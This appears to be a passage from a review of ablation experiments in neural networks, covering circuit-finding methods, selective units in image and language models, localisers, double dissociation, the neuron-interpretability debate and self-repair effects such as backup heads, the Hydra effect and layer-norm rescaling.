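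The weakest method was edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every ablation at once instead of performing each one. Gradients in these models were unusually small, possibly because of how the models were trained, so the test may be unfair to this method. A version that smooths the gradients did about as well as ACDC. In larger language models, ACDC seems to do better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while the smoothed method's circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%.

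Zero ablation produced errors in both directions. The table gives the share of answers that changed in two of the models.

| Component | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuit (model 20) | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Outside the circuit (model 4, median) | 0% | 0% | 75% |

In model 20, zero ablation completely missed a component that the program needs. In model 4, it made components that carried no information about the input look important. The training allows components outside the circuit to add a constant, and zero ablation removes constants. The training also used resample ablation to define what counts as outside the circuit, so these results aren't independent evidence that resample ablation is better. ACDC, which normally uses resample ablation, benefits from the training in the same way.

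The third requirement also has the weakness of single lesions because the training tested components outside the circuit one at a time. Two components that can compensate for each other's loss could therefore both pass. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all the outside components together, accuracy dropped sharply in some models, especially those that output a number instead of choosing a category. They attribute the drop to strict scoring of numerical answers and activity outside the usual range. In one model, 28.9% of answers were within 0.1 of the original and 84.1% within 0.25, so strict scoring probably explains much of the loss there. Hidden redundancy could explain some of the rest, and testing for it would require ablating the outside components in smaller groups.

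## Ablating units chosen by what they respond to

Researchers can't test every combination of parts, so they usually decide in advance which ones to silence. An obvious choice is the units that respond to whatever they are studying, such as units in an image network that respond mainly to dogs. Ablating these units may not impair the recognition of dogs as expected, because a network can recognise dogs without needing every unit that responds strongly to them.

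### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience and applied it to networks that sort images into classes. A unit's class selectivity is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average activity for the class that drives it most and μ₂ is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 2/4, or 0.5. The score is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one.

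The researchers zeroed one unit at a time in three networks. One classified handwritten digits, one sorted small photographs into ten classes, and one sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 classes. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the ten-class network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

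Some of the negative correlation is to be expected, because selectivity rises from early to late layers while ablations do more damage in early ones. Pooling the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any of them. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, the early ones accounted for most of the negative correlation and the later ones showed no relationship. The results are good evidence that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but much weaker evidence that selective units may harm a network.

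Unusually, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in these networks. The units can't output negative numbers, and if many of them output zero for most images, zero is more typical for them than their average.

### Losses confined to a few classes

A network can lose much of its ability to recognise one class while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed this in an AlexNet they had trained to distinguish 365 kinds of scene. Zeroing a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zeroing a unit that responded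 to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

For more than half of the units in that layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This figure somewhat exaggerates how specialised the units are, because some of the 365 classes will lose a few points by chance, and the researchers used the worst-affected class for each unit. But chance can't explain why ablating the bed unit affected bedrooms, or a loss as large as 50 points.

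More selective units also tended to cause larger losses in their worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues therefore considered both sets of results compatible, with selectivity predicting damage to single classes but not to overall accuracy. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accepted the relationship but called it weak. They put the correlation at about 0.22 in magnitude, so selectivity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the worst-class loss (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. A unit's response therefore seems to be a better guide to which class will lose accuracy than to whether the loss will be large.

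Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units, just as cutting feedback in a trained network can't show what the network could have learned without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective units by penalising class selectivity during training. One of their networks became 2.5 times less selective without losing accuracy. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they conclude that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can impair them. A network can therefore rely on a bed unit to recognise bedrooms, even though a network without one could recognise them equally well.

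### Removing units in groups

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that do the same job, so Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

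In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau and colleagues (2020) tested a larger scene classifier, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They measured how well it could tell one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Removing the four units that mattered most for ski resorts reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81% to 64%, and removing the top 20 reduced it almost to the level of guessing. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy stayed close to its original level. The 20 units were therefore necessary for this test and nearly sufficient.

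Bau and colleagues picked these units by the damage their removal caused, then examined what they responded to. The top four responded to things you would expect at a ski resort, such as snow. This shows that important units can have understandable responses, but not that every unit that responds to snow is important.

The same study also examined a network that generates pictures of churches. Some of its units were active wherever a tree appeared. When the researchers switched these units off, the trees disappeared and the network filled the gaps with plausible buildings. Switching units on could add objects. Activating "door" units put a door on a wall but had little effect in the sky. These results are more informative than a drop in accuracy because general damage would be unlikely to remove trees so neatly or to add a door. They also show that the effect of activating a door unit depends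 on what the rest of the network is drawing at that spot.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked for redundancy by removing pairs of units. Their network classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had only 20 units in its first hidden layer, so single units mattered much more than in AlexNet. In the examples they describe, removing one unit lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 44.5 points. Unit 19 mattered mainly for the digit 1. But when the researchers removed it together with unit 12, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s, all of which it had classified correctly after losing either unit alone. For those images, the two units behaved like the OR system, in which either part is enough.

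Some removals improved performance on one digit. Removing unit 5 alone raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.1 points, removing unit 10 alone raised it by 0.5 points, and removing both raised it by 5.2 points. Training seems to have improved accuracy on the other digits at the expense of some 5s.

Meyes and colleagues also tested whether a damaged network could recover. They removed a quarter of the channels in one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers, and retrained the network with the earlier layers fixed. One pass through the training images restored accuracy to within a percentage point of the original. They then alternated further damage with retraining until about 80% of the layer's channels were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 percentage points of the original.

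This recovery doesn't show that the missing channels were redundant, because the network could use 1.2 million labelled images to relearn what it had lost. The drop in performance before any retraining is a better guide to what the trained network was using.

### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences and while they read lists of made-up words. This kind of test is called a localiser. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localiser to 18 language models. For each unit, they compared the size of its activity (ignoring the sign) in the two conditions using the statistic

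t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activity for sentences and for non-words, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. A high t means the unit is reliably more active for sentences than for non-words.

The researchers then zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t. This caused severe deficits on language tasks, while zeroing the same number of random units did not. In their illustration, an intact model continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps", and a damaged one produces unconnected words and punctuation. The selected units' activity also predicted recordings from human language areas better than random units' activity did. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that language models contain specialised language units, just as the brain contains specialised language areas.

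Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the damage may have come from a few abnormal units. Some units in language models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and just rounding their values can ruin a model. They argue that a localiser based on differences in activity is likely to pick these outliers, and that zeroing them would damage the model whether or not they are involved in language.

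The formula for t weakens the first part of this objection. If a unit's activity is 20 times as large in both conditions, the numerator and denominator of t both grow 20-fold and t stays the same, so large activity alone doesn't get a unit selected. But an outlier whose activity differs reliably between sentences and non-words will be selected like any other unit, and zeroing it could do far more harm than zeroing a typical one. Random units are a poor control for this because, if a model has ten outliers, a random 1% of its units will usually include none of them. A fairer comparison would use units with similarly large activity that don't prefer sentences, or replace each unit's activity with its average instead of zero.

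Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network in another way, by finding the circuits for ten tasks in each of five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as recalling a capital city. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11.

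The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task, so the form tasks did not share one distinct set of connections. But a circuit for one form task could perform other form tasks better than use tasks. This suggests some shared mechanisms for linguistic form, though much less concentrated than a single language network would be.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports more sharing. It used the same kind of localiser, but compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since different kinds of agreement are more like each other than agreement is like word meaning. The methods also differ, because a localiser finds units that respond in both cases, while the circuit method finds connections that affect the answer in both.

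### Localisers for other abilities

A later study by some of the same researchers found that localisers often failed for reasoning about people and for mathematics. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared hard and easy arithmetic.

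They zeroed the 1% of units that the localiser ranked highest, the 1% it ranked lowest, or a random 1%. Across the benchmarks, losing the top units did not impair performance significantly more than losing the others. On one set of mathematics problems, losing the lowest-ranked units did the most damage. Losing the mathematics units also impaired theory-of-mind performance more than losing the theory-of-mind units did.

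This kind of localiser always selects 1% of the units, whether or not the model has any specialised ones. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is about 1,300 of 131,000 units. With only ten stories in each condition, many of these could rank highly by chance. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of examples, and suggest looking inside each layer as well as at its output. Their results show that the method can't be assumed to work for abilities other than language. They didn't retest the original finding about language, so their results don't contradict it.

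*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a more positive result from 20 models. Ablating theory-of-mind units generally impaired pragmatic reasoning compared with ablating the least active units. Pragmatic reasoning is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Jamaa and colleagues had found that ablating the least active units can be surprisingly harmful, which makes them a demanding control in some models. However, they may differ from the selected units in size as well as function.

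Reproducing the symptoms of brain damage is not good evidence that the right units were silenced either. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) tried to match the errors that people with aphasia make when naming pictures. Disturbing random units matched the patients' errors as well as disturbing units chosen by a localiser. The comparison covered the patients as a group, and at that level the amount of damage seems to have been enough to produce the pattern. The choice of units might still matter for matching individuals.

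### Double dissociation

If ablating a set of units impairs language but leaves arithmetic intact, the two abilities dissociate. But a single dissociation may only mean that the language test is easier to disrupt, so neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which a second lesion impairs the ability that the first one spared and spares the one it impaired. For example, people with Broca's aphasia speak with difficulty but often understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand poorly.

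A double dissociation rules out the simplest alternative to specialisation. Suppose two tasks depend on a single shared resource, and performance on both improves as the resource increases. If Anna does worse than Ben on the first task, she must have less of it, so she can't do better than him on the second. If she does do better, the tasks can't depend on one resource alone.

Many researchers took a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules, one for each task. David Plaut (1995) gave a counterexample in *Double dissociation without modularity*, using an artificial network that reads words by way of their meaning. One set of connections leads from the letters to units that represent meaning. A recurrent loop, called the clean-up pathway, then moves a rough or incomplete meaning towards the nearest one the network has learned. The same units and connections process both concrete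 words, such as names of objects, and abstract words.

Damage to the connections from letters to meaning impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more. Concrete words had many more features of meaning in this network. If the damaged letter-to-meaning connections still supplied some of those features, the clean-up pathway could usually fill in the rest, so concrete words relied heavily on that pathway. Abstract words had too few features for the clean-up pathway to help much, so they depended more on the letter-to-meaning connections.

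The two pathways could themselves be called modules, since they have different jobs, but neither job is to read concrete words or to read abstract ones. The double dissociation shows that the two lesions removed different things, not that the network is divided along the lines of the categories in the test.

Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place varied widely in their effects, depending on which connections were lost. Two patients could therefore show opposite deficits partly by chance. Researchers can average over many random lesions in an artificial network, but neurologists are limited to the patients available.

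*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 language models. The study selected units by multiplying each unit's activity by its gradient, which estimates how much changing the unit would affect the model's error. This comes closer to measuring importance than activity alone does. Ablating the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Ablating the English units did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. Choosing the units another way reversed the asymmetry.

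The study also added the two effects together and found a positive total in every model, but the total can be positive without a double dissociation. Suppose ablating the Chinese units harms Chinese by 0.5 more than English, while ablating the English units harms English by 0.1 less than Chinese. The total is 0.4, even though both sets of units matter more for Chinese. The result is strong evidence that the two sets of units do different things, and weaker evidence that each language has its own units.

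### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

In all of these experiments, researchers assume that a unit can have a specific function. Researchers now disagree about whether single units in language models do. The disagreement is mostly about the units inside MLP blocks, which are called neurons.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) stated the common view at the time, that a neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, as in the earlier example of two units that represent three features. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activity as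 a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread this evidence. He had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which InceptionV1 appeared to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

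Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. He attributes many apparent mixtures of jobs to growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

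*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron with activity a adds a × w, where w is a fixed list of numbers. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

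In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons only ever contribute one. For instance, when a neuron's activity is negative, it adds the opposite of w.

Other work supports studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those units, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. This doesn't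 mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because the selection changes from token to token, and a neuron that is weak on one token may be essential on the next.

Two blog posts by pseudonymous authors question how far this result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests of 23 models with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a single function, an explanation that involves 286,000 of them is not simple. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that the findings may depend on the texts used, and suggests trying nonsense, unfamiliar patterns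 and malicious prompts.

### What the dispute means for ablation

The effect of ablating a neuron depends on whether the neuron carries only one concept and whether that concept depends only on that neuron, and either can be true without the other.

| | The neuron carries one concept | The neuron carries several concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **The concept depends on this neuron** | ablation removes that concept alone | ablation removes it and damages others |
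| **Many neurons carry the concept** | ablation has little effect | ablation slightly weakens several concepts |

Under the older view, most neurons belong in the right-hand column, so ablating one is a poor way to test a concept. Researchers should then ablate the direction, or combination of neurons, that represents the concept. If Cammarata is right, most neurons belong in the left-hand column, and ablating one should have side effects only on related concepts.

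For facts, the evidence favours the lower left of the table. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An ablation test for a fact should therefore remove the whole group.

The choice of test questions also matters, as the "John" neuron shows. A researcher who asked only about software might find that ablating the neuron impairs knowledge of password crackers, and conclude that this is its job. Questions about the Gospels would show that this conclusion is wrong. The neuron would still have a single, understandable job, but to identify it the researcher would need to examine the neuron's output and ask a wide enough range of questions.

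## Self-repair after ablation in language models

A model can still get a fact right after losing one neuron because other neurons carry the same fact. Later components can also change their output after an ablation and offset part of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single pass through a model with fixed weights, so relearning can't explain it, though relearning might explain an animal's recovery over several days.

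### Completing a sentence with the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first clear case of self-repair in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

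A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured the right name's lead, which is its logit minus the other name's. The lead averaged 3.56, enough to make the right name about 35 times as probable as the other (e³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35). The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

Three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, do most of the copying. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. At the end of the sentence, these heads read mainly from the position of the correct name and raise that name's logit. Two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10, read from the same position but lower the name's logit.

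Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers together. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, which kept the grammar but removed information about which name was repeated. The lead fell by only 5%. They selected eight heads that now had a strong effect on the output and called them backup name movers.

Before the ablation, four of the eight heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two read mainly from the repeated name. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have responded to the ablation, so they are better described as redundant than as backups that switch on. They receive nothing from the ablated heads, because 9.6 and 9.9 run in parallel with them in the same layer and 10.0 is in a later one.

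The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery. After the name movers were ablated, they lowered the correct name's logit less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to compensate for missing units because it was trained with dropout.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the answer's logit when everything later is held fixed. It is easy to calculate in a transformer because the logits come from the residual stream, where the components' outputs add up. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything later respond.

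Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Later changes have made up the other 1.4, or 70% of the head's direct effect. As a formula,

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

This is a net figure. Some later components may have depended on the head's output and contributed less to the logit without it. If they lowered the logit by another 0.5, the other later components must have raised it by 1.9. Early layers often have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because they mostly prepare information for later layers.

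A model can also keep giving the right answer without any self-repair. Suppose the right name leads by 3.5 and the ablated head supplied 2.0 of that. If nothing else changes, the lead falls to 1.5, and the model still chooses the right name. Accuracy would not change, even though the head's whole contribution is gone.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a larger model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On each of 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, they resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, using its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then measured the logit of the answer the intact model ranked first.

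"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two kinds of compensation. In its examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer add more to the answer's logit. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top answer, also compensated by lowering it less after the ablation.

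When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together compensated for about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, so the compensation was highly predictable, though this does not mean it was 92% complete. Other attention layers contributed more to the compensation after early ablations, while at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

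These results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2 small. It is less clear why training would produce self-repair, since a model never loses a layer in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor models that can compensate.

The two kinds of compensation can produce the same total effect. Suppose again that a head adds 2.0. A later component might subtract 1.4 whenever the head is working, or a later backup component might add 1.4 only when the head is missing. In both cases, removing the head lowers the sum by 0.6.

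| Combined contribution to the logit | Later component opposes the head | Later component is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Head ablated | 0 | 1.4 |
| Later component ablated | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.6 and raises the later component's contribution by 1.4, whether that component opposes the head or is a backup for it. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to examine the later component in the intact model. Ablating it there raises the logit by 1.4 if it opposes the head and changes nothing if it is a backup.

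### Rescaling by layer normalization

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

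Researchers found self-repair even after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia models. In these models, the heads and MLP in a layer work in parallel, so no other head or MLP comes after a last-layer head. The compensation must come from the final layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S, proportional to the stream's size, before the model computes the logits.

A helpful head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it therefore makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains. If S becomes S′ after the ablation and no other component responds,

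change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale recovers 0.19, or 38% of the loss, because it acts on the whole logit. But it multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it can't restore an answer that the ablation has pushed out of first place.

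Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They sometimes describe this as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For the head that adds 2.0, 30% of the direct effect is 0.6, which would be 43% of the 1.4 that self-repair restores. The estimate is rough because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to stop extreme cases from dominating. An average of 30% could therefore come from full compensation on 30% of tokens and none on the rest.

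The amount of rescaling depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the intact head had also been raising it. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding S at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

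Other components do the rest of the compensating. Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons in the final MLP layer that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, whose final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most after they ablated one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

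Different neurons compensated on different texts. In Pythia-160M, each neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on at most 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in one direction and some in the other, and their effects largely cancelled out. Adding up only the most helpful neurons would therefore overstate how much the layer compensates.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that GPT-2 small has backup heads because several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed. The earliest one normally copies the name and marks the job as done, so removing it leaves the signal for the next head. In support of this, the backup heads copy names in some ordinary text with nothing ablated, and they start copying in the name task when given the name movers' usual input. But some heads with basic jobs, such as finding repeated sequences, don't seem to have substitutes,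 so this explanation can't apply to every head.

### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. In their view, later components respond to an important component in the same fixed way whether or not it is ablated. On this account, ablation changes the strength of the signal that later components receive, and the apparent repair is their usual response to a signal of that strength.

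Researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, they identified two "core" neurons, in layers 28 and 33. Replacing both neurons' activity with their activity on the partner statement cut the right answer's lead, summed over the two statements, from 9.50 to 4.38. The two neurons therefore account for about 54% of that lead.

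To compare different ablations, Ahmad and colleagues placed them all on one scale. If an experimenter sets a core neuron's activity to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activity on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's activity minus the statement's. A dose of +1 is the normal activity. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the activity that belongs to the opposite verdict.

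Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement, 1 on its false counterpart, and 2 on average over all statements.

| What replaces the neuron's activity | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| The average | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity from another true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Activity from another false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

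Zero ablation doubles the strength of the neuron's signal here instead of removing it. The doubled signal is correct for the false statement but reversed for the true one. Resample ablation either leaves the signal unchanged or fully reverses it, depending on which statement supplies the new value.

Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but the dose can be far from 0 when a neuron's activity barely differs between two statements. If the activity is 2.6 on another true statement and 2.2 on its partner, the same average of 2 gives a dose of −2. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses as far as 5.1 from 0. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving each prompt a different dose.

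### Counterweights in Gemma

Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons to a chosen dose and then measured how much each later component supported the right answer. To do this, they replaced the later component's activity with the activity it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose. Its contribution E is the resulting fall in the right answer's lead. They found that E roughly follows a straight line,

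E = own + γλ

where "own" is information that reaches the component by other routes and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. One with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes against the core.

One of Gemma's counterweights is a neuron in layer 38 that raises the logits of words like "wrong". In the intact model, it made the right answer less likely, contributing −1.42 on true statements and −0.72 on false ones. When the researchers reversed the core's signal (λ = −1), it contributed +0.47 and +0.61. These two conditions alone might suggest that the neuron had begun to support the right answer to compensate for the reversal.

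But the neuron may be counteracting the core in both conditions, which does harm while the core pushes toward the right answer and helps once it pushes toward the wrong one. In the fitted lines, the neuron's contribution at a dose of 0 is −0.33 on true statements and −0.10 on false ones. Simply removing the core's signal would therefore eliminate most of the neuron's counteracting effect without making its contribution positive.

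Of the 22 later components tested in Gemma, 17 responded reliably to the core, 14 as counterweights and 3 as relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where the lines explained 80% of the variance. They could also partly predict how strongly a component responded from the model's weights, by comparing what the core writes to the residual stream with what the component reads from it (rank correlation 0.82). This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation.

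A component with a negative slope may work against the answer, or it may be a backup that adds nothing at +1 and steadily more as the dose falls. Its contribution in the intact model distinguishes the two cases. In Gemma, the fitted lines put this contribution below zero for 12 of the 14 counterweights, so opposition is a good description of most of them.

### How far the dose account goes

The straight line is only an approximation. For the neuron in layer 38, it predicts −1.06 on intact true statements, but the measured value is −1.42. Across the four models, a curve predicted the responses to half doses better than the line did. Beyond full reversal, the responses level off instead of following the line. Zero and mean ablation often give doses in that range, so the line can't predict how much compensation they will produce.

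Ahmad and colleagues chose most of the components they tested because their weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. The high proportion of counterweights may therefore not hold for other components, or for tasks other than judging statements. The researchers also say their results don't rule out components that stay inactive until an ablation switches them on.

They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked, one per model. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because deleting a helpful output usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in the activity for the opposite verdict doesn't necessarily shrink it.

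The account only partly fits the results on the name task in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and tested the ten heads from the published circuit that come after them. Seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Its opposition weakened after an ablation, as the account predicts.

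The backup heads fit less well. Only four of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified followed the line, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Two more, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response, although every tested head responded reliably when contributions were measured a second way. The core can't affect the remaining two, 9.0 and 9.7. Wang and colleagues also found that the heads that took over had already been raising the right name's lead slightly, so an increase in their support is closer to a graded backup than to the release of a counterweight.

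### Interpreting a small ablation effect

If ablating a head changes the logit by only 0.6, the model's output depends little on that head under that particular ablation. Whether the head contributes little to the intact model depends on why the effect is small. If a counterweight was already cancelling the rest of the head's contribution, 0.6 accurately measures the head's net effect in the intact model. If a backup compensated after the ablation, the head had been supplying the full 2.0, and the ablation understates its contribution. Similarly, in mouse premotor cortex, the intact hemisphere's ability to restore a plan doesn't mean that the silenced side was contributing little.

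An experimenter can begin to separate the explanations by running the same ablation three times. The first run holds S and every later component fixed, the second lets only S change, and the third lets everything respond. If the logit falls by 2.0, 1.7 and 0.6 respectively, rescaling has restored 0.3 and the later components 1.1. The experimenter can then examine those components one by one.

| Explanation | Intact model | After the ablation | Further test |
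|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | another component already supports the answer | that component's output stays the same | ablate both and see whether the answer changes |
| Rescaling | S reflects the size of the whole stream | S shrinks and all logits grow | hold S at its original value |
| Counterweight | a later component opposes the head | its opposition weakens | ablate it in the intact model, which should raise the logit |
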